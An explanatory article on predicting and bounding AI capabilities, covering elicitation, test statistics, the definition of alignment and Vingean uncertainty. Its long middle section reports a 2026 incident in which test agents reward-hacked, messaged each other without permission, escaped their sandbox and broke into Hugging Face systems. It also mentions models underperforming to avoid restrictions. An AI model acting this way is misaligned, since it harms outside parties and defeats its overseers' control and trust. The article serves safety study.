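# Predicting and Bounding What an AI System Can Do Before It Is Used

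## What it means to predict or bound what an AI system can do

Predicting what an AI system can do means estimating, before anyone depends on it, which tasks it could carry out and which effects it could have. Bounding what it can do means justifying an upper limit, either by arguing that the system cannot exceed a stated level or by restricting it so that it lacks some power. AI companies, government institutes and independent researchers do this work because a modern AI system gets its abilities from training rather than explicit programming, so developers learn what it can do afterwards, mostly by testing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, notes that developers cannot always predict how a new model will behave and lists this as a gap in scientific understanding.

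### How a language model gets its abilities

A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text as a sequence of word fragments (tokens) and scores every token in its vocabulary by how likely it is to come next. In pretraining, the first stage of training, computers run the model on an enormous body of text and adjust the weights to raise the score of the token that actually came next. Loss is the average error of these predictions. The loss on a single token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, so a probability of one quarter gives a loss of about 1.39 and a probability of one half gives about 0.69. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Pretraining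 a leading model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months.

Loss measures how well a model predicts text, and a small drop in loss alone does not show whether a new model can debug a payroll program that the old one could not. Further training weakens the link between loss and ability. Developers train the pretrained model on chosen examples of good work, and then apply reinforcement learning, in which a human judge or an automatic check rewards some outputs and penalises others. Many models learn in this way to write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and can then use more or less computation on each question, known as test-time compute. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from these later stages and less from size, so a model's abilities are not fixed when pretraining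 ends.

A model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when developers surround it with software, called scaffolding, that runs in a loop. The model writes a command, the software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes the next command. This is why a model such as GPT-5 is distinct from a system such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat window, web access and filters.

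### One model in three settings

For example, a model with one fixed set of weights might be given a single task. It receives the source code of a small server program and must produce an input that lets an outsider take control of the program.

With no tools, the model has only the text of the code and a single reply. It has to work out how the program will behave without running it, and any mistake goes uncorrected. With a code interpreter, the same model can run the program, send it an input, read the error message and try again. With network access and a large computing budget, hundreds of copies can work in parallel, fetch specialist software and make thousands of attempts each. They can also reach real servers that run the same program.

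An AI system may be able to break into a server on one occasion and not on another, even if its weights have not changed, partly because the number of attempts may differ. If *p* is the chance of success in one attempt, the chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, a formula that *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) applies to language models. At *p* = 0.01, the chance of at least one success is 1% with one attempt, 63% with a hundred, and nearly 100% with a thousand.

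This arithmetic holds only if the attempts are independent and something can pick out the one good attempt from the many bad ones. The attempts are not independent if the model makes the same mistake every time. In this task the interpreter can easily identify a good attempt, since each attempt either breaks the program or does not. For a task with no such check, such as writing a legal strategy, a thousand drafts may leave the user no better off than ten.

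### Capability, propensity and practical power

A capability is what a system can do when it, or someone using it, makes the best possible attempt. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) give a philosophical account that a model has a capability just when it would reliably succeed if it "tried", which does not require the model to be an agent with intentions. They define the model as only the function that scores tokens and treat everything around it as background conditions, including the software that splits text into tokens. On this view, a claim such as "the model can find the flaw" is incomplete unless it states those conditions. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI abilities, similarly criticizes claims that omit how testers elicited the performance.

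Papers disagree about what it means for a system to do something "reliably". *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats capability as a stable pattern over many similar items, so one wrong answer shows very little, since it may come from an ambiguous question or a misread reply. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* treats a model as capable if a correct answer is within the range of what it produces, and sets the cut-off at a chance of between one in a hundred and one in a thousand. A company that sells a coding assistant should care about stable performance, while someone who worries about break-ins should care about the rare success, at least where the system can make a thousand attempts and check each of them.

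Propensity is what a system tends to do in ordinary use, as distinct from what it is able to do. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the example of a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but has a bias about age or gender, so its allocations are worse than its ability would allow. Capability and propensity also need different mathematics. In the standard model from educational testing, the chance of success is σ(*a*(θ − *b*)), where θ is ability, *b* is the difficulty of the item, *a* sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. More ability never lowers the chance of success in this model, but a tendency can be too strong or too weak. Suppose a model must choose between a sure $10, an even chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. The even chance is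 worth the most on average ($15), but an overcautious model takes the $10 and a reckless one takes the 1% chance, which is worth $5 on average. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore multiply two S-curves to get a hill-shaped curve, with the ideal range of propensity in the middle. In their tests on six families of language models, capability and propensity together predicted behaviour better than either did alone. This evidence is early, since the tests covered four traits, on easy multiple-choice questions, in models that the researchers had deliberately pushed one way or the other.

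For the server task, the relevant propensity is whether an agent told to attack one machine also tries to attack the one next to it. A model without tools could have this propensity but never have the chance to show it.

A system's practical power is the set of effects it can have on the world with given tools, access, computing power and human help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an AI system's setting by its criticality (the importance of the things the system acts on), its access (the channels through which the system can act) and its permissions (what the system has authority to do). For example, giving a system a network connection changes its access, while giving it an administrator's password would change its permissions.

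What an AI system can do also depends on who is using it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an actor on a ladder below a gate, which marks the point where some harmful outcome becomes feasible. AI can add some rungs, but the actor must already have the others. A novice with a perfect explanation of uranium enrichment still has no centrifuges, while a state with a civilian nuclear industry starts most of the way up. People can also make up for what a model lacks. Harding and Sharadin point out that inexperienced programmers might be able to use a model to create malicious software that the model could not create unaided.

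### Forecasting, evaluating and bounding

A capability forecast is a dated or conditional estimate, with stated uncertainty, of a capability that nobody has yet measured. For the server task, a forecast might be "if we train the next model with ten times the compute, it will solve between 30% and 60% of such tasks with a code interpreter." Evaluation means testing a model that already exists, but it also involves inference. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* argues that a score is evidence of a capability only under some theory of what it means to be capable at the task.

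To bound a system's capability is to set a ceiling that the system should not exceed. A forecast is a best guess that may prove too high or too low, but a ceiling that the system exceeds half the time is worthless. Some bounds rest on an argument, such as that a model cannot complete a dangerous task because it fails at far easier steps. Others rest on restrictions imposed by the developer. Disconnecting the network limits what the system can do in practice but leaves its capability unchanged, while removing texts about dangerous pathogens from the training data is an attempt to limit the capability itself.

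Arrangements can also fail. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026, that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment. They gained internet access, broke into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, and obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. In terms of the server example, the testers had set up a model with an interpreter but ended up testing one with network access.

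### Why a pass and a failure carry different weight

An AI system can do a task if there is some way to get it to succeed. Passing a test therefore sets a lower bound on what the system can do, but failing one doesn't set an upper bound, because the failure rules out only the method the testers tried.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) cites a case in which testing greatly understated a model's ability. In CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of buffer overflows, flaws in which a program writes more data than its reserved memory can hold. With new scaffolding from Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% in one attempt and 100% with several. An overseer who had taken 5% as the upper limit would have underestimated the model's single-attempt performance by a factor of fourteen.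 Such gaps are why elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance, is a large subject.

Repeated failures are stronger evidence than a single failure that a system lacks a capability, within limits. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi) treats a negative claim as a one-sided statistical test. The tester chooses a success rate that would be too high, then checks whether the results make any rate that high implausible. If the true rate were 1%, 300 independent attempts would all fail about 5% of the time, so 300 failures in a row are fair evidence that the rate is lower. But if the true rate were 0.5%, all 300 would fail about 22% of the time, and a thousand attempts would produce at least one success with a probability above 99%. The networked model can make a thousand attempts in a morning. The statistics also cover only the prompt,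 tools and budget used in the test, and they assume that the model performs as well as it can. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes experiments in which models scored lower than usual after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions.

A failed test can support an upper bound if the evaluator also assumes that the testers searched for abilities at least as well as any later user, or the system itself, will. Barnett and Thiergart accept that testers could meet this standard against amateur criminals, particularly if the testers can retrain the model for the dangerous task and the criminals cannot. They doubt that testers could meet it against states, and they deny that testers could meet it against a system that acts on its own account, since such a system might use abilities that no tester drew out. Their objection seems right for any bound based only on observed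 behaviour, but it has less force against a bound based on something physically missing, such as the centrifuges.

Passes also need some scepticism. The test questions may have been in the model's training data, or the model may have found a shortcut. If the models in the July incident had submitted the answers they stole, their score would have shown nothing about the skills under test, though the break-in itself set a lower bound on an ability the examiners had not set out to measure. Even a genuine pass is evidence only about tasks like those in the test. A model that answers 60% of a standard set of security questions will probably answer about 60% of further questions from that set, but that rate may not hold for the problems attackers and customers give it, which come from elsewhere.

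### When an estimate is needed

Decisions about a model fall due at several points in its life, and the evidence differs at each.

| Moment | Evidence at hand | Decisions still open |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Results from smaller and earlier models; the planned compute and data | Whether to train, on what data, and behind what security |
| During training | The loss so far; tests of unfinished versions | Whether to pause, change the data or tighten security |
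| Before internal use | Tests of the finished model with the company's own tools | Which staff, tools and permissions the system gets |
| Before release | Thorough elicitation, outside testers, experience from internal use | Whether to release, to whom, and with which safeguards |
| After release | Usage records, incident reports, methods that users discover | Updates, restrictions, or withdrawal if the weights are not public |

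Further down the table, the evidence about what a model can do improves, but fewer choices remain. Before training, every option is open, but there is no model to test. Once a developer has published the weights, thousands of people are finding out what the model can do, but nobody can recall it.

Most attention goes to assessing a model before its release, but that can be too late. Barnett and Thiergart argue that a thorough test before release may be enough to address misuse by outsiders, provided nobody steals the weights first, but that a powerful model with its own aims could do damage during training or internal use. The July break-in came out of an internal evaluation, and according to one timeline that CSIS cites, models still in training had used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits some weeks earlier. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025),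 a voluntary guide for developers of general-purpose AI, calls for evaluation throughout a model's life. According to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, developers run lighter tests at set trigger points, complete a full assessment before the model goes on the market, and keep monitoring it afterwards. Monitoring matters because new scaffolding, like Naptime's, can suddenly make an old model more capable than earlier estimates suggested.

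Researchers first have to ask whether predicting and bounding what an AI system can do is part of alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, and what judges can know in advance about a system more capable than they are. They then have to turn a feared outcome into something measurable, with a threshold at which safeguards are required. Before a model exists, they can forecast its capabilities from the scale of its training and the record of earlier models. Once it exists, they look for the most it can do, estimate how often rare behaviour will occur across a whole deployment, and work out what its test scores mean for real work. Developers can also try to design systems to lack particular capabilities. Finally, somebody has to decide how to act, usually while the estimate is still uncertain.

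## Why forecasting capability is counted as part of alignment

Whether forecasting capability belongs to alignment depends partly on what "alignment" means, and researchers use the word in at least two ways. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used it broadly in *AI alignment* (2015), an entry on the explanatory website Arbital. He defined alignment as the study of how to develop advanced machine intelligences so that running them produces good outcomes in the real world, and he explicitly included attempts to estimate how quickly an AI might gain capability once it passes certain thresholds. He compared the field to civil engineering, which has no separate theory of "bridge safety" because a bridge that falls down is a badly built bridge. LessWrong, a forum where many alignment ideas first appear, uses the same text for its *AI alignment*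 entry, which an editor last revised in February 2025.

Paul Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, gave a much narrower definition. He called an AI aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. If the AI buys apples because it thinks the operator likes them, and the operator prefers oranges, it has made a mistake but is still aligned. More knowledge or ability would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned. Christiano also excluded techniques such as locking an AI in a secure "box", which deal with a badly motivated system without changing its motives. On this definition, neither estimating what a system can do nor restricting it counts as alignment. By the time of an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), he was calling the narrow property "intent alignment", which leaves "alignment" free for other uses.

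### The argument over the word

Commenters on Christiano's essay argued at length about which usage should prevail. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, proposed dividing the problem into motivation (whether the system is trying to help) and competence (whether it is able to). He thought motivation posed most of the urgent danger, because a well-meaning system that lacks competence will probably cause small problems rather than catastrophes. Another commenter liked the division but wanted to keep "alignment" for the broader set of problems, worrying that the narrow usage made everything under competence sound less important, including hard problems such as defending people's values against manipulation by other AI systems.

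Christiano replied that the broad definition seemed to include any improvement that leads to better outcomes, such as making an AI better at predicting the world. Such a definition can't distinguish alignment from ordinary progress in AI. But he agreed that nobody should use a definition to decide which research matters most, and he withdrew a remark in his essay that had done so. He also described a compromise from an earlier discussion, under which alignment means either getting the AI to try to do the right thing or coping with the problems that arise when it doesn't. Limits on a system's powers would count as alignment under this compromise.

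Whether "alignment" means work on motives alone or the whole field affects how people interpret claims about priorities. If someone says that alignment is the most urgent problem in AI, a funder could reasonably act on either meaning. The choice of definition doesn't affect whether capability forecasts are useful to people working on motives. Christiano, the main proponent of the narrow definition, remarked in a separate thread that how fast AI gains capability is a relevant subproblem even under that definition, since knowing more about how AI will develop makes the narrow problem easier to solve. He also co-wrote *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), which argues that developers must be able to identify dangerous capabilities, and he helped to start ARC Evals, the testing group that later became METR. The case for that work has to rest on something other than whether it is called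 alignment.

### Four claims behind the case for forecasting

The case for estimating capabilities early rests on four claims:

- The harm that a flawed or misused system can do grows with what the system can achieve.
- Developers have checked their training and oversight methods only on systems up to a certain level of ability.
- Some abilities make it dangerous even to train or test the system that has them.
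- Safeguards take time to build.

If all of these are true, a developer who waits until a system has some capability before measuring it may find out too late.

The claim about harm is hard to dispute for a system that works against people or serves someone who does, because the system's ability limits the damage it can do. CSIS points out that a model can be dangerous without being misaligned, as when it obediently helps a malicious user. The relationship is less simple for honest mistakes, because a more capable system makes fewer of them but people also trust it with more. Suppose a new model fails a tenth as often as the old one. The expected harm rises tenfold if each failure does a hundred times the damage, but falls by 80% if each does only twice the damage.

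Abilities also don't all matter equally, since on CSIS's ladder a new ability helps only an actor who already has the others. This supports forecasting particular abilities in the hands of particular users more than forecasting a general level of intelligence.

### Methods that worked on weaker systems

A developer whose oversight methods have worked on fifty models has evidence about models like those fifty. If the next model is more capable, the earlier results may still be informative, but they no longer provide a statistical guarantee, because the new model doesn't come from the same population. Developers can use a capability forecast to learn in advance that a model will be more capable than those on which they tested their methods.

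One safety expectation that failed to carry over comes from *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (Christiano, 2023). Christiano wrote that agents built around language models might become as useful as humans before showing any serious reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. These agents would work in small steps, with the model in effect guessing at each step what a human would approve of. A commenter replied that developers would probably move towards reinforcement learning on whole tasks, which rewards the final result. Developers did rely heavily on reinforcement learning, and in August 2026 OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* named reward hacking as a primary driver of a serious break-in by the company's own agents.

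Christiano may have been right about the agents he described, but his expectation failed for agents that developers trained differently. The example supports the claim that safety evidence has a limited range. It also complicates the case for forecasting, because a method can stop working when training changes as well as when capability grows, and a forecast of capability alone would miss the change in training.

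### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 incident is the best evidence that testing a system can itself be dangerous. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a software flaw, on an unreleased research model and on GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the testers wanted to estimate the models' maximum cybersecurity ability, so they switched off the filters that normally stop a model from pursuing high-risk activity. They relied on an isolated environment to contain the models' actions.

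OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and some tasks turned out to be impossible. Agents without permission to communicate began leaving each other messages through a shared internal service, and some got from that service to the internet. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the agents' records for METR, with help from the safety organisation Redwood Research. They counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 that took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Between July 11 and July 13, the agents gained control of parts of Hugging Face's systems and obtained some private data.

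The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, although early accounts said they were looking for answers. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had a general method for producing the answers within hours, but had read a published description of ExploitGym and acted on the assumption that the scorer would reject any answer they got by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack could not have improved their scores. Adrien Carreira, who helped to write Hugging Face's own account, described the motive similarly. The agent "wasn't trying to break things", Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying, and it behaved with some caution.

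The trouble had started in training two months earlier. On May 8 an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not reach, and it tried to break into the shared service to get them. By May 26 agents had reached the internet. A developer would be unlikely to flag a spreadsheet task as a hazardous cybersecurity test. An assessment just before release would also have missed the research model that drove most of the later attack, because that model was never meant for release. According to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity.

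Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. After an alert on July 19, OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents, and it announced its involvement on July 21. It stopped the ExploitGym tests, locked away the research model's weights and, on July 25, ended all training and use of that model. It later paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI now requires automatic monitoring of the models' written reasoning whenever it trains or tests a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol with tools. When the most severe alerts go off, staff must pause the activity unless they can confirm a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI attributed some of its new safeguards to both the incident and the expected abilities of its next model, Astra.

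### A failure of estimation, of alignment, or of both

OpenAI underestimated what its agents could do. The company had tested its isolated environment, and it says the controls reflected its understanding of the threat at the time. The agents then found previously unknown flaws in the software around them. They also worked together, and Wijk and colleagues concluded that the group reached milestones no agent could have reached alone. Even an accurate estimate of what a single agent could do in isolation would not have covered this.

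The test was also circular in a way that is hard to avoid. ExploitGym measures how well a model can break software, and the testers relied on software to contain the model, so they could not know whether the container was strong enough until they had the result. Forecasting the model's capability beforehand is one way to address this. If the upper end of the forecast had included finding new flaws in commercial software, OpenAI would have had a reason to remove the shared service before the test started.

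But the agents' behaviour was also misaligned, in the narrow sense of the word. OpenAI identifies four patterns behind it: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents taking on goals from one another. Some agents noted in their written reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task, but carried on. Others refused to take part. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. It found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software. This change in propensity required no retraining. It points to a trade-off, because testers who want to see the most a model can do have to remove some of what keeps it from misbehaving.

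Poor use of the available evidence made both failures worse. In late May, an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. On June 27, staff traced an alert to an ExploitGym run and decided they did not need to stop it. On July 5, they discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of the shared service, and the tests resumed on July 7 after some repairs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. By early July, OpenAI had direct evidence that its agents could break the software around them and did not need a forecast to know it.

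CyberScoop (2026) reports OpenAI's conclusion that the intrusion was as much a failure of alignment as of security. Estimating capability is part of security, since engineers design defences against the attacker they expect. Either failure would probably have been harmless without the other. Less skilled agents with the same habits would have stayed inside the environment, and equally skilled agents that stopped at impossible tasks would have had no reason to leave it. The incident is strong evidence that some capabilities make training and testing dangerous, but weaker evidence that better forecasting would have prevented the harm, because OpenAI did little with the direct observations it already had.

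Much of this account also relies on what OpenAI has said. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company, looked almost entirely at the period from July 7 to July 13, and used AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, for much of the reading. Their remit did not cover the events in training, the quality of the safeguards or OpenAI's response.

### How long safeguards take

OpenAI's repairs show that safeguards can take a long time to put in place. On August 26, five weeks after disclosing its role, the company still had its largest planned training run on hold, and it described the engineering work as substantial and costly.

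But even when safeguards take a long time to put in place, measuring a model's capabilities comes too late only if the developer can't or won't wait. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes a scheme that relies on tests instead of forecasts. Developers evaluate their models for dangerous capabilities, and whenever a model fails, its developer pauses certain work and notifies the others, who pause related work too. They resume once adequate precautions are in place.

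Suppose a safeguard takes six months to build, and tests at the end of training show that a new model needs it. A developer willing to pause leaves the model idle for those six months, while one unwilling to pause runs it behind the old safeguards. Either developer could have had the safeguard ready on time with a good forecast six months earlier. When everyone is willing to pause, a forecast mostly saves money. It becomes a safety measure when competitors won't pause, or when the harm happens during the test meant to trigger the pause, as it did in July.

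A developer could also avoid forecasting by treating every new model as if it had the most dangerous abilities it could plausibly have. But that would mean isolating every model, which would make some training tasks harder to run. OpenAI had the shared service because some of its training tasks needed web pages or software packages. Forecasts help a developer decide which models need to be isolated.

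### Whether a well-aligned system needs bounds

Some people object that predicting and bounding what an AI can do treats only a symptom. In *Omnipotence test for AI safety* (2016), Yudkowsky asks what would happen if an AI suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome it chose. If the result would be bad, he argues, the designers have written a program that in some sense wants to hurt them and is held back only by its ignorance and weakness, and they should write a different one.

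This seems right as a goal for designers. If a system tries to get around a limit, the limit is likely to weaken as the system improves, and the July agents spent days looking for ways around theirs. But nobody can run the test, because nobody can make a system omnipotent. In a related debate, one commenter defended designs that are safe only while the gap in ability between their parts stays below a certain size, provided that the designers can say fairly precisely what that size is. Anyone who takes that position needs capability estimates to know whether the gap is still small enough.

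Good motives also don't remove every danger. Christiano defines alignment relative to an operator, so an AI that faithfully serves a criminal is aligned with that criminal. He also accepts that an aligned AI can make serious mistakes, such as building another AI that is not aligned.

### Whether the research speeds up AI

Another objection is that studying what AI systems can do will help make them more capable. Elicitation often involves inventing better tools and prompts, and published results may attract investment. Anthropic said in 2023 that it rarely published capabilities research, to avoid speeding up progress.

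Christiano answered the objection in his 2023 post, which defended sharing test results, test tasks and some details of how agents work. He accepted that this information can speed up AI development, since people who have underestimated AI may invest more after seeing it, and researchers may get ideas from a clear account of what current systems fail at. But he thought the effect was small, because people who build language models already know what the models can do, and the information mostly reaches outsiders, including policymakers. He also doubted that progress depends much on any single published idea. Within two months of GPT-3's release, several people had independently discovered that it did better when it wrote out its reasoning.

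Part of Christiano's argument is about timing. Suppose some research brings AI forward by one day now, but uses up easy improvements that others would have made later, slowing later progress by *r* days. If a day of preparation later is worth *v* times a day now, the net effect is *rv* − 1. Christiano guessed that *r* was about 0.5 for research on language-model agents, and that *v* was about 2 for technical safety work, because researchers can do more once they have powerful systems to study. These values give a net effect of zero. He thought *v* was higher for policy, and *v* = 4 gives a gain of one day. But he was sympathetic to values of *r* anywhere from 0 to 0.9, and with *r* = 0.2 even *v* = 4 gives a small loss. The disagreement is about the values of *r* and *v*, and these guesses are too uncertain to settle it.

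Christiano estimated that the benefits of sharing the information are five to ten times as large as the harm from acceleration, though he called this a wild guess. He saw the main benefit as helping developers avoid underestimating their systems, which leads them to take too few precautions. For example, they may wrongly assume that a model can't tell a test from real use or can't undermine human control. The July incident fits that description well. It is also an example of a harm his estimate left out, the damage that measuring a capability can do directly. His argument is strongest for publishing results about existing systems. It is weaker for publishing new elicitation methods or large sets of training tasks, which other developers could use to build stronger models.

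### What limits cost

Limiting AI capabilities can also prevent valuable uses. In cybersecurity, the skills that help attackers also help defenders, so a developer that removed them from every model would weaken defenders too. CSIS reports that Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events from the intrusion in hours rather than days. It also reports that AI systems in a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 patches.

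A company that restrains itself may also fall behind its competitors. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon, so limiting its own models would achieve little beyond a delay. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that competitors stop together to avoid this problem, but that works only if they all comply.

Neither drawback is a reason to avoid forecasting. A developer that expects a dangerous skill to appear in six months can arrange for defenders to get it first, as CSIS recommends, while one that discovers the skill just before release has to release it to everyone or to no one. The objection does hold against broad limits that developers impose because they don't know what their models can do, but better estimates would make fewer such limits necessary.

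### False assurance

The most worrying objection is that a forecast may make people feel safer than they are. CSIS warns that pre-release tests can't predict every risk, and the same is true of estimates made before there is anything to test. A company under commercial pressure may also prefer the forecast that lets it proceed.

Even the lessons of July could mislead in this way. OpenAI says that if its current monitoring had been running, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew the details of the case when it made this assessment, and the next group of agents may behave differently.

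Still, a developer that declines to forecast relies on an estimate anyway. When OpenAI chose how tightly to isolate its agents, it relied on an estimate of what they could do, whether or not anyone had written it down. Writing the estimate down, with a range and the evidence behind it, would let outsiders challenge it before the test begins and let the company track how often its estimates are wrong.

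## What can be known in advance about a system more capable than its judges

Estimating what a system can do is harder when the system is better at the task than the people judging it. The novelist Vernor Vinge ran into a version of this problem when he proposed a story about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." To work out what a much cleverer character would do, an author would have to be as clever as the character.

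Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* makes the general claim that in any domain too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent can't predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov over six games in 1997, as Nautilus' *Why the Chess Computer Deep Blue Played Like a Human* (2014) recounts. If an amateur could predict each of Deep Blue's moves exactly, she could make those moves herself against Kasparov and play as well as Deep Blue. She can't play that well, so she can't predict them all. Neither could Deep Blue's programmers, who were weaker players than their program.

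A commenter on the page objected that anyone could predict Deep Blue's moves by working through its program with pencil and paper. This is true in principle, but the commenter accepted that it would take far too long. Vinge's principle therefore applies to judges who rely on their own skill and have limited time. Running a second copy of the program would also reveal the next move, but that would be a test of the system rather than a prediction.

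### Unsure of the moves, sure of the result

Deep Blue's programmers still knew in advance that it would probably win. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* describes how an observer, as she becomes convinced that an agent is highly intelligent, grows less confident about its next action and more confident about the outcome.

A thought experiment separates confidence about a player's moves from confidence about the outcome. Before each of Deep Blue's turns, an observer assigns a probability to every legal move. If there are 20 legal moves and she knows nothing about chess strategy, she can give each one 5%, and over many such turns, the moves she gave 5% will be played about 5% of the time. RandomBlue is an imaginary player that picks its moves at random using her probabilities. On each turn, she makes the same forecast for both players, but she expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose.

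An observer with unlimited computing power could trace every line of play, so her beliefs about the moves would already contain everything she believed about the result. A real observer, who can't trace every line, believes that Deep Blue will win because she knows it selects moves for their chance of winning. That knowledge isn't included in the probabilities she assigns to its moves.

The difference is clearest after a surprising move. Suppose the observer thinks that move X gives the player a 60% chance of winning and move Z only 20%, so she puts the probability of Z at 5%. If RandomBlue plays Z, the random draw has produced a bad move, and she should expect RandomBlue to lose sooner. If Deep Blue plays Z, its search must have rated Z above every other move, including X. She may have overrated X a little, but she probably underrated Z by a lot, so she should now think Deep Blue is doing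 better than she expected.

Kasparov seems to have mistaken a random move for deep strategy in a game against Deep Blue. According to The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov*, one of the machine's designers said that a glitch in the first game had stopped it from selecting any of the moves it had analysed, so it made a random one. Kasparov won that game, but Nate Silver has argued that the move badly shook his confidence (reported in Boyd, 2015). Boyd thinks nobody will ever fully understand how it affected his play. A surprising move is evidence of skill only if the observer has good reason to think that a skilled process chose it.

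Deep Blue's programmers had reason to be confident about its results because they had written the procedure it used to compare moves. Developers of language models have written no comparable procedure, because the models' behaviour comes from training. Their confidence has to come mostly from the model's record on earlier tasks, which is weaker support when the task is new.

Observers can sometimes also predict an agent's methods without knowing its goals. Arbital gives the example of a giant alien machine. Someone who found superconducting cables inside it could guess that they carried power efficiently, without knowing what the machine was for. Similarly, an overseer might expect agents with very different goals to seek more computing power, since it would help with most goals.

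### Options nobody thought of

An agent is cognitively uncontainable when its judges can't imagine or search through all the options open to it. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* presents superior intelligence as the classic cause but allows for others. A program less competent than a person overall may search among options that people rarely consider, and Arbital explains most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things this way. Judges therefore can't assume they will foresee a system's behaviour just because they are better at the task.

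In the strong form of cognitive uncontainability, the agent knows facts that its judges don't and can use them in strategies the judges would not recognise as successful even if they saw them beforehand. Someone in the eleventh century who wanted a cooler house could have understood running river water over nearby surfaces, but would not have recognised a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution, because they did not know the facts that make it work.

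It is hard to justify a low upper bound on what a system more capable than its judges can do, because the judges have to rule out every route to a higher level, including routes that depend on facts they have never heard of. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* gives the example of people in the tenth century trying to put an upper limit on twentieth-century technology. They could have imagined larger ships and stronger horses, but not radio, so their limit would have been far too low.

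The problem is worst in what Arbital calls rich domains, where more computing power keeps producing better solutions. Human psychology is one of its examples, so it would be difficult to defend a confident ceiling on how persuasive an AI could become. In tic-tac-toe, which is not rich, people can explore the whole game and play it perfectly, so even a perfect opponent can only draw with them. Some very hard problems are not rich either. If one good solution is hidden among options that all look equally bad, as with the code to a combination lock, a wrong guess gives no hint of where to search next, and a more intelligent agent may do little better than a person.

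The limit on tic-tac-toe also depends on the agent being able to act only on the board, but the computer running the game is part of the real world. Arbital gives the hypothetical example of an agent that manipulates its own circuits to create a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch the human player. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was a real example.

### Which limits hold against a more capable system

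Whether an upper bound still holds when a system becomes more capable depends on the assumption behind it. Suppose overseers want to show that an AI system can't open a safe locked with a random twelve-digit code. They could make several claims.

| What the limit rests on | Claim about the safe | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | The system can't find a flaw in the lock | A better system |
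| Information | Ten guesses succeed about once in 100 billion attempts | A leaked code, or a pattern in how the owner chose it |
| Time | At one guess a second, trying every code takes about 32,000 years | Faster guessing, or a method that avoids guessing |
| Physics | The system can't send a signal to the safe faster than light | An error in the overseers' physics |
| Access | The system has no way to operate the lock | A connection that the overseers missed, or a person who helps |

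A limit on skill is the least durable, because greater skill is exactly what a more capable system has.

Missing information can limit how well a forecaster predicts, however intelligent the forecaster is. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, gives the example of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. A forecaster who knows only the coin's bias can do no better than put the probability of heads at 0.7 on every toss. Her average squared error is then 0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.21, and unlimited computing power can't reduce it. A forecaster with a good enough camera, however, might work out how the coin will land. Zhou and colleagues note that some things look unpredictable only until someone finds a pattern in them with a new method.

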